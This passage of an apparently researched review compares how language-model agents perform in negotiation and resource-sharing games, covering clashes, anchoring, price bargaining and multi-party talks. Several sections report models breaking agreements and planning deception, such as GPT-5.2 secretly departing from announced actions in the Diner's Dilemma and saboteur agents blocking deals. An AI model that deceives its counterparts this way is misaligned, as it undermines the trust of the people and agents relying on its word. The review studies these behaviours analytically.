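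In the silent divide-a-dollar games, by contrast, pairs of similar models earned more. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different games and models, and only one allowed conversation. Each figure in the table here comes from about 40 games, and rounds within a game are not independent. The 12-point gap in clashes between the best mixed pair and GPT-5 Mini's self-play is therefore more convincing than the table's small differences.

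### What pairs learn from earlier rounds

The models rarely repeated an outright failure. In games where the projects stayed the same, pairs submitted exactly the same purchases again after only 0.6 per cent of clashes, but after more than half of the rounds without a clash.

Pairs can change their purchases after a clash and still clash again. Yao and colleagues call clashes effective learning signals because pairs earned points in 83.3 per cent of the rounds that followed one. But pairs avoided a clash in 84.3 per cent of all rounds, so they did no better than usual after one. They may still have learned something, since most clashes occurred in scenarios where clashes were more likely.

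Pairs were worse at improving an allocation that had worked. In 339 cases, a pair had avoided a clash but missed the best total and could try again with the same projects. Pairs repeated their purchases unchanged in 29.2 per cent of these cases, a pattern Yao and colleagues call stubborn anchoring. It was more common in fully compatible games (46.0 per cent) than under strong conflict (28.3 per cent). The figure for compatible games is the clearer sign of failure, because in those games at least one player could have earned more without the other earning less.

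Yao and colleagues tested whether shared history helps by erasing one player's memory after every round in half of the games and telling the models that they faced a different opponent each time. On average across the three compatibility ratios, GPT-5 Mini's self-play pairs reached the optimum 6.3 percentage points less often in these games, and Qwen's 7.7 points less often. Sonnet's pairs reached it about 4 points more often. Sonnet may have depended less on memory because it usually used all of its messages, while the other two often submitted their purchases early.

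Memory could also hurt performance. In fully compatible games, Qwen reached the optimum in 38 per cent of rounds with the same partner and in 50 per cent with changing partners. After a round that was suboptimal but had no clash, Qwen pairs that kept their memory repeated it in 31 of 51 cases. Pairs whose memory was reset had to negotiate again, and repeated it in 5 of 24.

The reset is closer to a test of memory than of new partners, because the "new" opponent was always the same model. A truly new partner may matter less to models than to people. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared how human and model pairs shared wording while describing things to each other. People reused more of each other's wording as the rounds went on, from about 10 per cent of turns to more than 30 per cent, while artificial pairs of people who had not spoken to each other stayed near zero. Model pairs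 shared wording in 95 to 100 per cent of turns from the start, whether the pair was real or artificial, so their agreement came from common habits rather than a shared past.

### Equal splits, turns and first proposals

In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both players asked for the same quantity of a shared resource, and 48.8 per cent of these rounds missed the best total. Yao and colleagues call this perfunctory fairness and regard it as a shortcut that saves the players from finding out what each of them needs. In the first scenario, for example, if each player takes five stone, the first player has two it cannot use. If the second player gave up one stone, the total would rise from 22 to 27.

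However, about 48 per cent of all rounds also missed the best total, if clashes count as misses. Without clashes, the figure is about 32 per cent. Yao and colleagues don't say which count they used for equal splits, so rounds with equal splits may have done somewhat worse than other rounds or about equally well.

How many points players lose by splitting equally depends mostly on how compatible their goals are. Claiming at most half of everything works well in the strong-conflict scenarios above, but it earns only 26 of 40 points when one player wants all the stone and the other all the wood. An agent that always proposes halves would therefore lose the most points with the partners it should find easiest to agree with. Sonnet split equally most often, in 15.9 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7 per cent.

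As in the Battle of the Sexes, the models rarely took turns getting the larger reward. The player with the larger reward changed from one round to the next 16.3 per cent of the time, and only 2.2 per cent of games alternated throughout. The 16.3 per cent figure may be too high, because the formula can count a move from equal to unequal rewards as a change. Taking turns was also difficult because the models couldn't see each other's points and had to ask who had earned more.

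Here too, taking turns would have done more to make the split fairer than to raise the combined score. In the first scenario, two agents who take turns getting 27 and 2 points earn a combined 29 a round, only 2 more than a pair that stays at 18 and 9.

In 12.9 per cent of rounds, one player told the other what to take, usually in the first message and before either had described its projects. Yao and colleagues consider it harmful to accept such proposals so early, but doing so does not look like a mistake in the first round of games with fixed projects. Players followed 20.4 per cent of those proposals exactly, and about 60 per cent of the ones they followed led to the best total, compared with 52 per cent of all rounds. The criticism is stronger for games with new projects every round, where only about 41 per cent of the proposals players followed led to the best total. Sonnet accepted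 44 per cent of proposals, Qwen 32 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 21 per cent.

### When both players can see all the projects

Some of these failures could come from players not knowing what their partners need. Yao and colleagues tested this in 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 Mini, listing both players' projects in the opening prompt. They chose this pair as the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, but Qwen and Sonnet did worse in their reported results.

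| | Projects hidden | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds at the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Needless equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Imperfect allocations repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Conflicting beliefs about the game | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Broken commitments | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The last two rows come from a language model that labelled the conversations.

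Needless equal splits nearly disappeared once both players could see what they lost by splitting equally. This suggests that the models had split equally mostly because they lacked information, rather than from a strong preference for equality. Conflicting beliefs almost vanished too. The design had probably caused some of them by giving both players' projects the same names. In one game, one player insisted that "project_c" needed two stone and the other that it needed five gold and one wood. Each was correctly describing its own project, and the prompt had stated that the two players' projects were different.

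Players clung to an early plan twice as often. Yao and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem lies in the interaction, since the players knew everything they needed and still did not renegotiate. Their conclusion is persuasive for fully compatible games, where the share of rounds at the optimum fell from 69.4 to 64.4 per cent.

Under strong conflict, stubborn anchoring may be a reasonable convention. When the partner stayed the same and the projects were visible, clashes in these games fell from 11.2 to 3.8 per cent and efficiency rose from 78.1 to 89.0 per cent, yet only 23.8 per cent of rounds reached the optimum. A pair that agrees on 18 and 9 and repeats this every round would produce similar figures. The pair would count as stubbornly anchored, but it could only improve the total by leaving one player with almost nothing. The repetition rate for this test combines all three compatibility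 ratios, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in repetition is harmless in this way.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), which covers a different negotiation, supports the view that information is not enough. Models that were given their partner's preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Requiring models to say what they wanted in return for each concession made single moves look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

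Instructions also had mixed effects in the sharing game. In 20 strong-conflict games between Qwen and Sonnet, telling the players to describe their projects first reduced clashes from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent and raised the share of rounds at the optimum from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. Telling them to think about the partner's goals lowered that share from 20.7 to 16.3 per cent. This drop is three or four rounds out of 80, so it is weak evidence that thinking about the partner does harm.

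### Agreements that fail at the moment of purchase

Making projects visible hardly changed how often players broke their word. In one of two examples that Yao and colleagues print, GPT-5 Mini accepted its partner's proposal that it take eight stone and two wood, leaving two stone and eight wood for the partner. Each player could then complete a project worth 9 points. GPT-5 Mini ordered what it had promised. Its partner recalculated, noticed that ten wood would let it complete its project twice, and ordered all ten. Together they had asked for twelve wood, so both got nothing.

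In the other, Qwen proposed to take six stone and leave four, and Sonnet agreed and submitted its purchase. Qwen then announced that it would take all ten and that Sonnet could use the remaining stone, although none would be left.

Yao and colleagues attribute such cases to a loss of common ground, the shared understanding that a conversation should build. They argue that the models agree on a quantity in conversation but don't apply it when they make the purchase. They describe the first example as amnesia and report that the partner's final reasoning contained no reference to the agreement. But the partner assumes in that reasoning that GPT-5 Mini took "around 5-8 stone as discussed". The partner had kept the number for stone and overlooked the one for wood, which is a narrower failure than forgetting the agreement.

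The rival explanation is deliberate defection, and Yao and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the two. Deliberate defection fits these examples poorly. The agreements had allocated all of the resource in question, so, unlike a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that ordered more than agreed could not gain if its partner had kept to the agreement. In both cases the partner had already submitted its purchase. Qwen gave up a safe 18 points for a chance at 27 that existed only if Sonnet had broken the agreement.

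Some broken commitments may have been deliberate. The labelling model marked a broken commitment in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and in 41.7 per cent of those that ended in a clash. About 60 per cent of the rounds with a broken commitment did not end in a clash, and in these a player could have profited from misleading its partner. The label also covers loose statements, such as "leaning toward" a resource, so some of these rounds involved no real agreement. The prompt may also have encouraged deception, since its sample reply contains the private thought "I should bluff." One could look for deliberate defection by comparing what each player earned after breaking its word with what the promised purchase would have earned.

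Models sometimes plan to break their word in games where they gain by doing so. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models write a private plan, announce an action and then choose, over ten rounds. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, the players share a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 96.7 per cent of the time in this game, and had nearly always planned to do so. In another game, where one player must accept a loss for the group, it had planned only 4.5 per cent of its departures. The models had to state separately in their plans what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

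An earlier study by some of the same researchers points the other way. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had supposedly promised, then asked them to act in games played once. The models broke these promises in 56.6 per cent of cases, and most did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. GPT-5 Mini broke half of its promises in games with two options and five-sixths in games with six. A model that chose the same action whatever it had promised would produce these rates, so GPT-5 Mini was apparently ignoring the promises it had been assigned rather than using them to deceive.

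Models in a mixed group can also treat announcements differently. *When Agents Lie* placed one Llama-4-Maverick among four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma. The GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap dish but then ordered the expensive one, while Llama tended to order the cheap dish after their announcements. Llama earned 0.82 per round on average and the others 2.37. In the sharing game, a player who takes more than its agreed share of a scarce resource usually ruins the round for itself too, which may be one reason mixed pairs did comparatively well there.

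Reminding models of the agreed quantities just before they purchase would help distinguish between the explanations for broken agreements in the sharing game. Models that had lost track of the agreement should then keep it, while those that intended to break it, or misjudged the consequences of doing so, would probably still break it.

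## Price negotiations between models of different developers

In a price negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on one price. Each has a private limit, which is the highest price the buyer can pay, or the lowest the seller can accept, before walking away becomes the better option. If the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $60, any price in between benefits both, and the surplus is $40. At a price of $85, the seller gets $25 of the surplus (62.5 per cent) and the buyer gets $15 (37.5 per cent). The deal rate is the proportion of negotiations that end in agreement, regardless of how the surplus is divided.

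The two sides take turns, so whoever replies already knows the offer, which makes agreement much easier than in the demand game.

### A supply contract with private demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They adapted a 2015 model of supply contracts by Feng, Lai and Lu. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one, with a standard deviation of 10. Only the buyer knows its type. The seller knows that the two types are equally likely, and both sides know the cost and the retail price.

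An extra unit earns $30 if it sells and loses $30 if it doesn't, so the best order equals average demand. Allowing for units that will probably go unsold, expected revenue is $4,561 for an order of 80 units and $2,161 for 40. Subtracting production costs leaves a surplus of $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low, so a profitable deal always exists.

A high-demand buyer may gain by posing as a low-demand one. If the seller leaves either type a fraction *s* of the surplus, an honest high-demand buyer gets 2,161*s*. A high-demand buyer that poses orders only 40 units on the low-demand terms, can expect to sell them all, and gets 239 + 961*s*. Posing is more profitable only if *s* is below about 20 per cent.

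Delay is costly too. For each round after the first, a player's profit shrinks by a patience factor that both sides know. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 agreed in round three counts as $81, and with a factor of 0.4 it counts as $16. The talks last at most ten rounds, and both sides get nothing if they fail. If there were no private information, Rubinstein's solution would give a buyer who proposes first

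(1 − δ<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>B</sub>δ<sub>S</sub>)

of the surplus, where δ<sub>B</sub> and δ<sub>S</sub> are the buyer's and the seller's patience. With a factor of 0.9 for the seller and 0.4 for the buyer, the buyer gets only 16 per cent, even though it proposes first. Liang and Xu computed a corresponding equilibrium with private demand, in which the players agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

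### Each model against a copy of itself

In 2,160 self-play negotiations with free-form messages, the models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, which left only 66.2 per cent of the surplus after discounting, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium.

The buyer's share of the surplus varied widely between models:

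| Developer | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 53.9% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% |

The three developers ranked in the same order when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers and when they removed discounting. However, the buyer's prompt has a section on its "private advantage" and the seller's has one on its "information disadvantage", so the shares may partly reflect how each model reacts to such wording.

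Patience affected the division much less than it should have:

| Patience of buyer and seller | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% |

Liang and Xu describe this as compression toward equal division. It could reflect a norm of fairness, but the second row suggests a simpler explanation, that the models may have given the patience factors too little weight. Lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share hardly moved. Underweighting patience would produce the same averages even without such a norm. Individual deals also varied widely. Even with equal patience, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, though part of this comes from differences between the models.

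One of Liang and Xu's criticisms is that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones least often when they were impatient, which is when the equilibrium gives them most reason to do so. The table shows, however, that impatient buyers were getting about 40 per cent of the surplus, and posing pays only when their share is below about 20 per cent. Honesty was probably the better choice because the sellers were so generous.

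### Three flagship models against one another

Self-play results cannot show why a buyer's share is as high as Qwen3-Max's 91.4 per cent. The model may be a hard buyer, a soft seller or both, and self-play cannot separate these effects because the same model plays both roles. A model that is equally hard in both roles would split the gains about evenly, as would one that is equally soft in both.

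Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max negotiate with each other, 480 times per pairing, with each model buying in half of the negotiations. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. Averaged over each model's two opponents, Gemini took 66.7 per cent of the surplus as buyer and 47.9 per cent as seller. GPT-5.2 took 54.7 per cent as buyer and 43.3 per cent as seller. Qwen took about 60 per cent as buyer but only 27.3 per cent as seller.

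These averages are hard to compare because each model faced a different pair of opponents. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both bought from Qwen, the softest seller, but Qwen could not buy from itself. The next table shows the buyer's share with self-play results included, so every buyer faces the same three sellers.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
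| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen gets the largest share of any buyer from every seller, and as a seller it concedes the most to every buyer. Its extreme self-play result therefore comes from both roles, although Liang and Xu emphasise only its weakness as a seller. GPT-5.2 and Gemini are about equally firm as sellers. Gemini's average as a seller is higher because it sold to GPT-5.2, the weakest buyer of the three, which GPT-5.2 could face only in self-play.

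Qwen earned more than GPT-5.2 when buying from Gemini ($957 against $691 before discounting), but it took longer to reach a deal (an average of 4.7 rounds against 2.8). A rough calculation from the average number of rounds puts Qwen's discounted profit above GPT-5.2's if the buyer's patience is 0.9, but below it if patience is 0.7. The prompts asked the models to maximise discounted profit, so holding out for a larger share was not always the better strategy.

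The models' private reasoning suggests some reasons for these differences. Gemini opened with offers that would give it 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen as seller mostly added a margin to its cost. Qwen's sales also produced less total surplus, 92 to 94 per cent of the maximum, compared with at least 97.9 per cent in the other pairings. Liang and Xu caution that their design cannot show which part of a developer's training causes such habits.

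Within one model family, the more capable model got a larger share. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3 per cent from a GPT-5-mini seller, while a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9 per cent from another GPT-5-mini. This pattern did not hold across developers. All three flagships are highly capable, yet their shares as sellers to the same buyer differed by up to 25 percentage points, or by more if self-play is included.

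### PieArena and the difference between price and packages

Earlier comparisons of models as negotiators were small, and *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* covered only four models. In 2024, Davidson and colleagues used negotiation to study how well language models act as agents, and called for skill ratings like those of chess players. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed such a rating for 13 models, using scenarios from business-school courses.

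The cross-play covers three scenarios. In Service Quote, the two sides haggle over the price of a contractor's job. Hire Talent and IP License involve several terms, so a good package can increase the total surplus. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each has a private outside option. Each model negotiated with every other model six times in each role in each scenario.

The rating treats a model's share of the surplus as a function of the difference in skill:

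expected share = logistic(θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub> + first-speaker effect + role effect).

θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the two models' skills, and the logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Equally skilled models each get half if the other effects are zero. This method distinguishes a share of 51 per cent from one of 90, which a count of wins does not. It also corrects for unequal roles. In Service Quote, one role would get about 62 per cent if the models were equally skilled. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage there.

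Without extra help, GPT-5 ranked first in Service Quote, with a skill of 0.46, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked eleventh, with −0.32. Leaving aside the effects of role and speaking order, these scores imply a split of about 69 to 31 in GPT-5's favor. In the other two scenarios combined, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first and GPT-5 fourth, though their confidence intervals overlap. A model's rank in price haggling is therefore a poor guide to its rank in negotiations over several terms.

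Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 in the supply-chain game but not in these price negotiations. In Service Quote, Gemini 3 Pro's skill was −0.004 and GPT-5.2's was 0.098, a small difference that is within the uncertainty. In the other two scenarios, their skills were almost equal. The supply-chain results may depend on features such as private demand or known discount factors, so someone choosing between these models shouldn't treat them as a general ranking of bargaining strength.

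Zhu and colleagues also used self-play, which they call mirror-play, to measure how much surplus a model creates with its copy. In a job-offer scenario, 23 pairs of trained students reached 87.4 per cent of the possible total, two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0 per cent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0 per cent. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in cross-play, against other models, on Hire Talent, a very similar scenario. Pressing for a large share may work well against other models but lead two copies to overlook trades that would benefit both. The two scores also measure different things, since a model can take a large share of a small total. When Zhu and colleagues prompted the models to track the other side's preferences and plan each round, Claude Opus 4.5's mirror-play result rose to 90.3 per cent.

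GPT-5 also haggled well against people. In a property sale against 68 trained students, it took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average.

### The choice of a model as a move

If a firm can choose its negotiating agent, that choice is itself a move in a game, called a meta-game. The options are the agents, and the payoffs are what the agents earn against each other.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues estimated such a game in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. Nine versions of language models, along with trained and rule-based agents, divided items that the two sides valued differently. The researchers judged the agents by the total value they created, by whether either side would prefer the other's items, and by regret, the loss from not using the best available agent. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest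 to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models showed weaknesses under deliberate pressure from a rigid strategy.

The same method applies to the supply-chain results if we ignore the cost of delay. If firms can use different models for buying and selling, Qwen3-Max is the best buyer against every seller. The best reply for a seller is GPT-5.2, which keeps 40.9 per cent against Qwen, compared with Gemini's 38.8. That pair is an equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, though the seller's choice rests on that two-point difference. If each firm must use one model for both roles and buys as often as it sells, Gemini does best against all three models, so every firm would choose it. Average profits in dollars lead to the same choices.

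Both equilibria differ from what a single ranking of the models would suggest. A firm that only buys would reject Gemini, and a firm that buys and sells would reject the strongest buyer because that model sells so badly. The choice might change again if delay were penalized, since Qwen takes the longest to buy.

### Language models beside a fixed concession rule

A language model can beat other language models and still be a mediocre negotiator. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, compared nine models with purpose-built programs in a simulated freight market. Carriers and shippers negotiate rates over at most 12 turns. A matching procedure then pairs them, with shippers preferring the cheapest carriers and carriers preferring the best-paying shippers. Each language model played 40 negotiation days in each role, alongside three programs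 on its own side of the market.

The simplest of the three, R, follows fixed rules. It opens with an ambitious price, makes smaller concessions each time and accepts offers more readily as its turns run out. The second, OPT2, calculates which offer has the highest expected value, and the third, ML2, was trained to imitate OPT2. The language models did significantly worse than OPT2 and ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and four were inconclusive. Two of the four wins came from models that often scored zero because they failed to secure a match, which was still better than R's negative average as a carrier.

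As shippers, eight of the nine models earned significantly less than R. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose average profit of $1,264 was the highest of all, though not significantly higher than R's $1,163. One of the eight, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, timed out on nearly every call because the workstation was too slow, so its result reflects the hardware.

These are open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, so the results don't show how GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro would do. They do show that a carrier can find a match every day and still get low prices. As carriers, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and ML2 all matched every day, but on average ML2 earned $69 above the route's reference price, while Qwen2.5-7B earned $136 below it. On an average-priced route in this market, the lowest rate a carrier may accept is about $142 below the reference. Qwen2.5-7B was apparently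 selling close to its limit, and its low prices would also have made it attractive to shippers.

### A shared convention or a readiness to close

The three flagships had a 100 per cent deal rate with one another, but their divisions of the surplus are inconsistent with a shared convention. A common rule, such as equal shares or 60 per cent for the buyer, should produce a similar buyer's share whichever models meet. The buyer's share instead ranged from 43.0 to 79.0 per cent across the six combinations of buyer and seller, and reversing the roles within a pair changed it by 7 to 18 percentage points.

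A particular pair of models might still develop its own convention, but not in these experiments, where every negotiation started without a record of earlier deals. Any common expectation had to come from training or from the prompt. The prompt stated that the proposer gets the larger share, but buyers in self-play did hardly better when they proposed first (54.1 per cent) than when they proposed second (52.8 per cent).

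A simpler explanation for the deal rate is that the models were ready to accept any profitable offer. They earned nothing if they failed to agree, and some contract always benefited both sides. In PieArena, where walking away also has value, deal rates in cross-play ranged from 78.9 per cent for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5 per cent for Grok-4.1-Fast. PieArena's scenarios differ in other ways too, so the outside options may not be the only reason for the lower rates.

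Some weaker models accepted unprofitable offers. Liang and Xu's three baseline models reached a deal 96.8 per cent of the time, but 19.2 per cent of their deals left one side with an expected loss, although the prompts forbade accepting one. Without those deals, their deal rate would have been about 78 per cent. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of loss-making deals, 36.2 per cent. The flagships also closed deals readily, but they made no loss-making deals in self-play and only three in 1,440 negotiations with each other.

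Negotiations in which no deal can benefit both sides test more directly whether models will walk away. Zhu and colleagues used one to select their models, keeping only those that ended every run without a deal. In it, a buyer wants full freedom over a site, the seller insists on preserving its current use, and no price can compensate either side. The 13 models they kept can therefore walk away from an obvious conflict, but recognizing this one requires no arithmetic. Arithmetic mattered in one of Liang and Xu's examples, where a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units with an expected revenue of $2,161 and said this left it a small profit.

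## Multi-party talks that end without agreement

GPT-5.2 reached a deal every time Liang and Xu had it negotiate a price with another developer's flagship model. But in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), GPT-5.2 agents that kept no notes reached no agreement in any of 90 five-party negotiations. Three other model families did barely better. Unlike the models in Yao and colleagues' resource-sharing game, which made agreements and then broke them, the models in these five-party talks rarely reached an agreement at all.

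### Five parties and a regulator

Andric modelled the talks on negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency brings together the parties that a planned rule would affect. In the first scenario, a Capital Markets Authority discusses limits on trading with a large bank, an investment bank, a trade association and a public-interest group. In the second, the industry presents a single position through its association. In the third, a grid authority discusses emergency electricity cuts with manufacturers, data-centre and telecom operators, utilities and a coalition for essential services.

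The talks last at most 15 turns, or three per agent. On its turn, an agent reads the last five turns of the public record and its private brief, which ranks its objectives and sets its red lines. It then chooses one of five actions (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and adds a short rationale. There are no points, so an agent can't calculate what a deal is worth. Every prompt also states that the authority will decide unresolved issues after the final turn "based on positions taken".

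A program classifies the ending from the last ten turns. It records a compromise if at least 30 per cent of the actions are concessions and these come from two or more agents. It records a consensus if at least 80 per cent of the actions, including all of those in the last full round, are support or concessions. Otherwise the authority decides, and Andric counts the talks as ending without agreement. Talks can therefore count as ending in agreement even if the five parties have not all accepted a text.

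### What the ledger records

Andric compared three conditions. In NONE, the baseline, agents give an interpretation of the situation, an action and a rationale. NATIVE uses the same format but switches on the developer's own reasoning mode, in which the model thinks privately before it answers. In LEDGER, reasoning is off, but each agent updates five private notes before it acts:

- the concessions it has made
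- the concessions the others have made
- the current state of the talks
- its assessment of its opponents
- the issues still open

Each note may contain up to five sentences. At its next turn, the agent gets its notes back and overwrites them. No other agent sees them. The public record covers five turns, so with five parties an agent without notes would see little more than each party's latest move. The notes can preserve an earlier concession.

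The table counts negotiated endings. Each ledger column covers 15 runs per model.

| Model | NONE | NATIVE | LEDGER, divided industry | LEDGER, united industry | LEDGER, electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | No reasoning mode | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

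Altogether, agents reached agreement in 1 of 180 runs in the baseline, 0 of 135 with reasoning and 141 of 180 with the ledger. When Andric raised DeepSeek's output limit from 768 to 1,024 tokens a turn, 2 of 45 runs with reasoning ended in agreement.

Reasoning did change how some talks failed. GPT-5.2 countered on every turn of all 45 runs. DeepSeek's agents were more flexible. In 14 of their 15 electricity runs, at least one agent opposed or countered early and later supported or conceded, but they made only eight concessions in 225 turns. Andric read the closing turns of these runs and found that the parties were still rejecting a core demand in every one, usually the utilities' clause on recovering costs, so the classifier had not missed a deal in them. Where agents only countered, someone would have to read their proposals in the same way to see whether their positions had moved closer.

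### Was agreement possible?

To check that the rules allowed agreement, Andric replaced the models with simple programs in the first scenario. The most successful program became more likely to concede as time ran out, with probability (*t*/15)<sup>β</sup> at turn *t*, where β varied between agents from 0.5 to 3. With β = 1, the probability was one in three at turn 5 and two in three at turn 10. After an agent running this program had softened twice and seen others soften twice, it switched to support.

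Five such agents reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Agents that waited for the others to soften enough reached it in 7, and agents that always countered never did. Reciprocal agents also never reached agreement. They conceded mainly after someone else had softened, and although reciprocity can maintain cooperation, an agent had to concede first in these talks.

The programs show that agents can produce the pattern the classifier tests for, but not that an acceptable rule existed, because the programs chose actions based on the time and the others' moves, without weighing objectives or red lines. The ledger runs are better evidence that one did, since those agents had the same briefs as the agents that failed. Some may have conceded more than their briefs allowed, though. Comparing the final terms with each party's red lines would show whether any did.

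### Missing memory, weak pressure or the prompt

The ledger's success suggests that the other agents failed because they lost track of concessions. Andric tested this mostly with Gemini in the first scenario. The agents reached no agreements with a longer output limit, free-form private notes or any of three other five-field notebooks. They also reached none when given a ready-made summary of how far each party had softened its position and how many turns remained. Andric concludes that agents must write down the state of the negotiation themselves.

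The test with the summary doesn't establish this. Agents given the summary countered on every turn, so there were no concessions to include in it. The summary also left out the ledger's notes on opponents and open issues, although Andric describes it in the abstract as the same notes. Giving agents the notes from a successful ledger run would be a fairer comparison.

The ledger may also lead agents to infer that they ought to make concessions, because they must list them every turn. Andric removed the language of concessions from the ledger and all ten runs still ended in compromise, so that wording is not responsible. But a ledger that tracks progress towards a deal could still encourage agents to make one. The uniform results fit this explanation. Gemini's agents compromised in 42 of 45 ledger runs, whereas real negotiated rulemaking reaches full consensus in roughly a third of cases. Andric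 therefore treats the ledger as proof that agreement is reachable, not as a realistic model of negotiators.

Weak pressure to close may also explain why talks end without agreement. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated a job offer. The share of pairs that reached a deal was 4 per cent when the prompt stated a time limit once, at the start, and 32 per cent when every message also gave the remaining time. A repeated reminder to act with urgency, with no numbers in it, led to even more deals. When the pairs had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, at least 98 per cent reached a deal.

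Andric's agents saw the turn number and the limit on every turn, which is the kind of deadline these pairs handled well. But they faced no clear loss from missing it. If the parties didn't agree, the authority would settle the matter with no stated penalty, and because it would decide "based on positions taken", each party had a reason to keep its position firm. The authority was also one of the five parties, so it would make the decision itself if the talks failed. Andric points out that this rule applied in every condition and so can't explain the ledger's effect. It may well explain why almost every run without the ledger failed. A fallback that hurt all five parties would test this.

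Sehgal and colleagues also report mixed evidence on whether models do better when they write down the state themselves. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 35.7 per cent of deals when it had to estimate the remaining time before acting, and 23.7 per cent when the program supplied the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini did better with the supplied time.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, show that five-party talks can end in agreement even when one party secretly wants to prevent a deal. Their agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, with up to 15 rounds for each. In every round one party proposed a complete package, the others voted, and four of the five had to accept. In the main setting, two of the four honest parties were prompted to bargain hard, but every project had at least eight packages that met all four honest parties' minimum scores. Without memory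 of earlier projects, the agents still reached a deal on 41.5 to 99.5 per cent of projects, depending on the model. Voting may have helped, because it forces a yes or no on a definite package, whereas Andric's agents could always make a counteroffer.

Memory of earlier talks did little by itself to raise the rate of agreement. In some versions, agents rated how much they trusted the others after each project and carried only these scores forward. They usually identified the saboteur within a few projects. In a second setting with one hard bargainer, Grok 4.1 Fast agents agreed on 45.5 per cent of projects without scores and on no more than 45 per cent with them. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores, the rate rose to between 58 and 68.5 per cent. The same guidance did not significantly change the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

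Many talks failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a package that every honest party could accept. This happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed talks with trust scores in the main setting, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The hard bargainer usually identified the right party to distrust, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

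### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning has helped more in two-party games. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, October 2025) reports on self-play in three games, in English, German and Italian. In one game the players split items they value differently, in another they arrange objects identically on two grids, and in the third they agree which items to keep on a sinking balloon. The table gives the average score out of 100.

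| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
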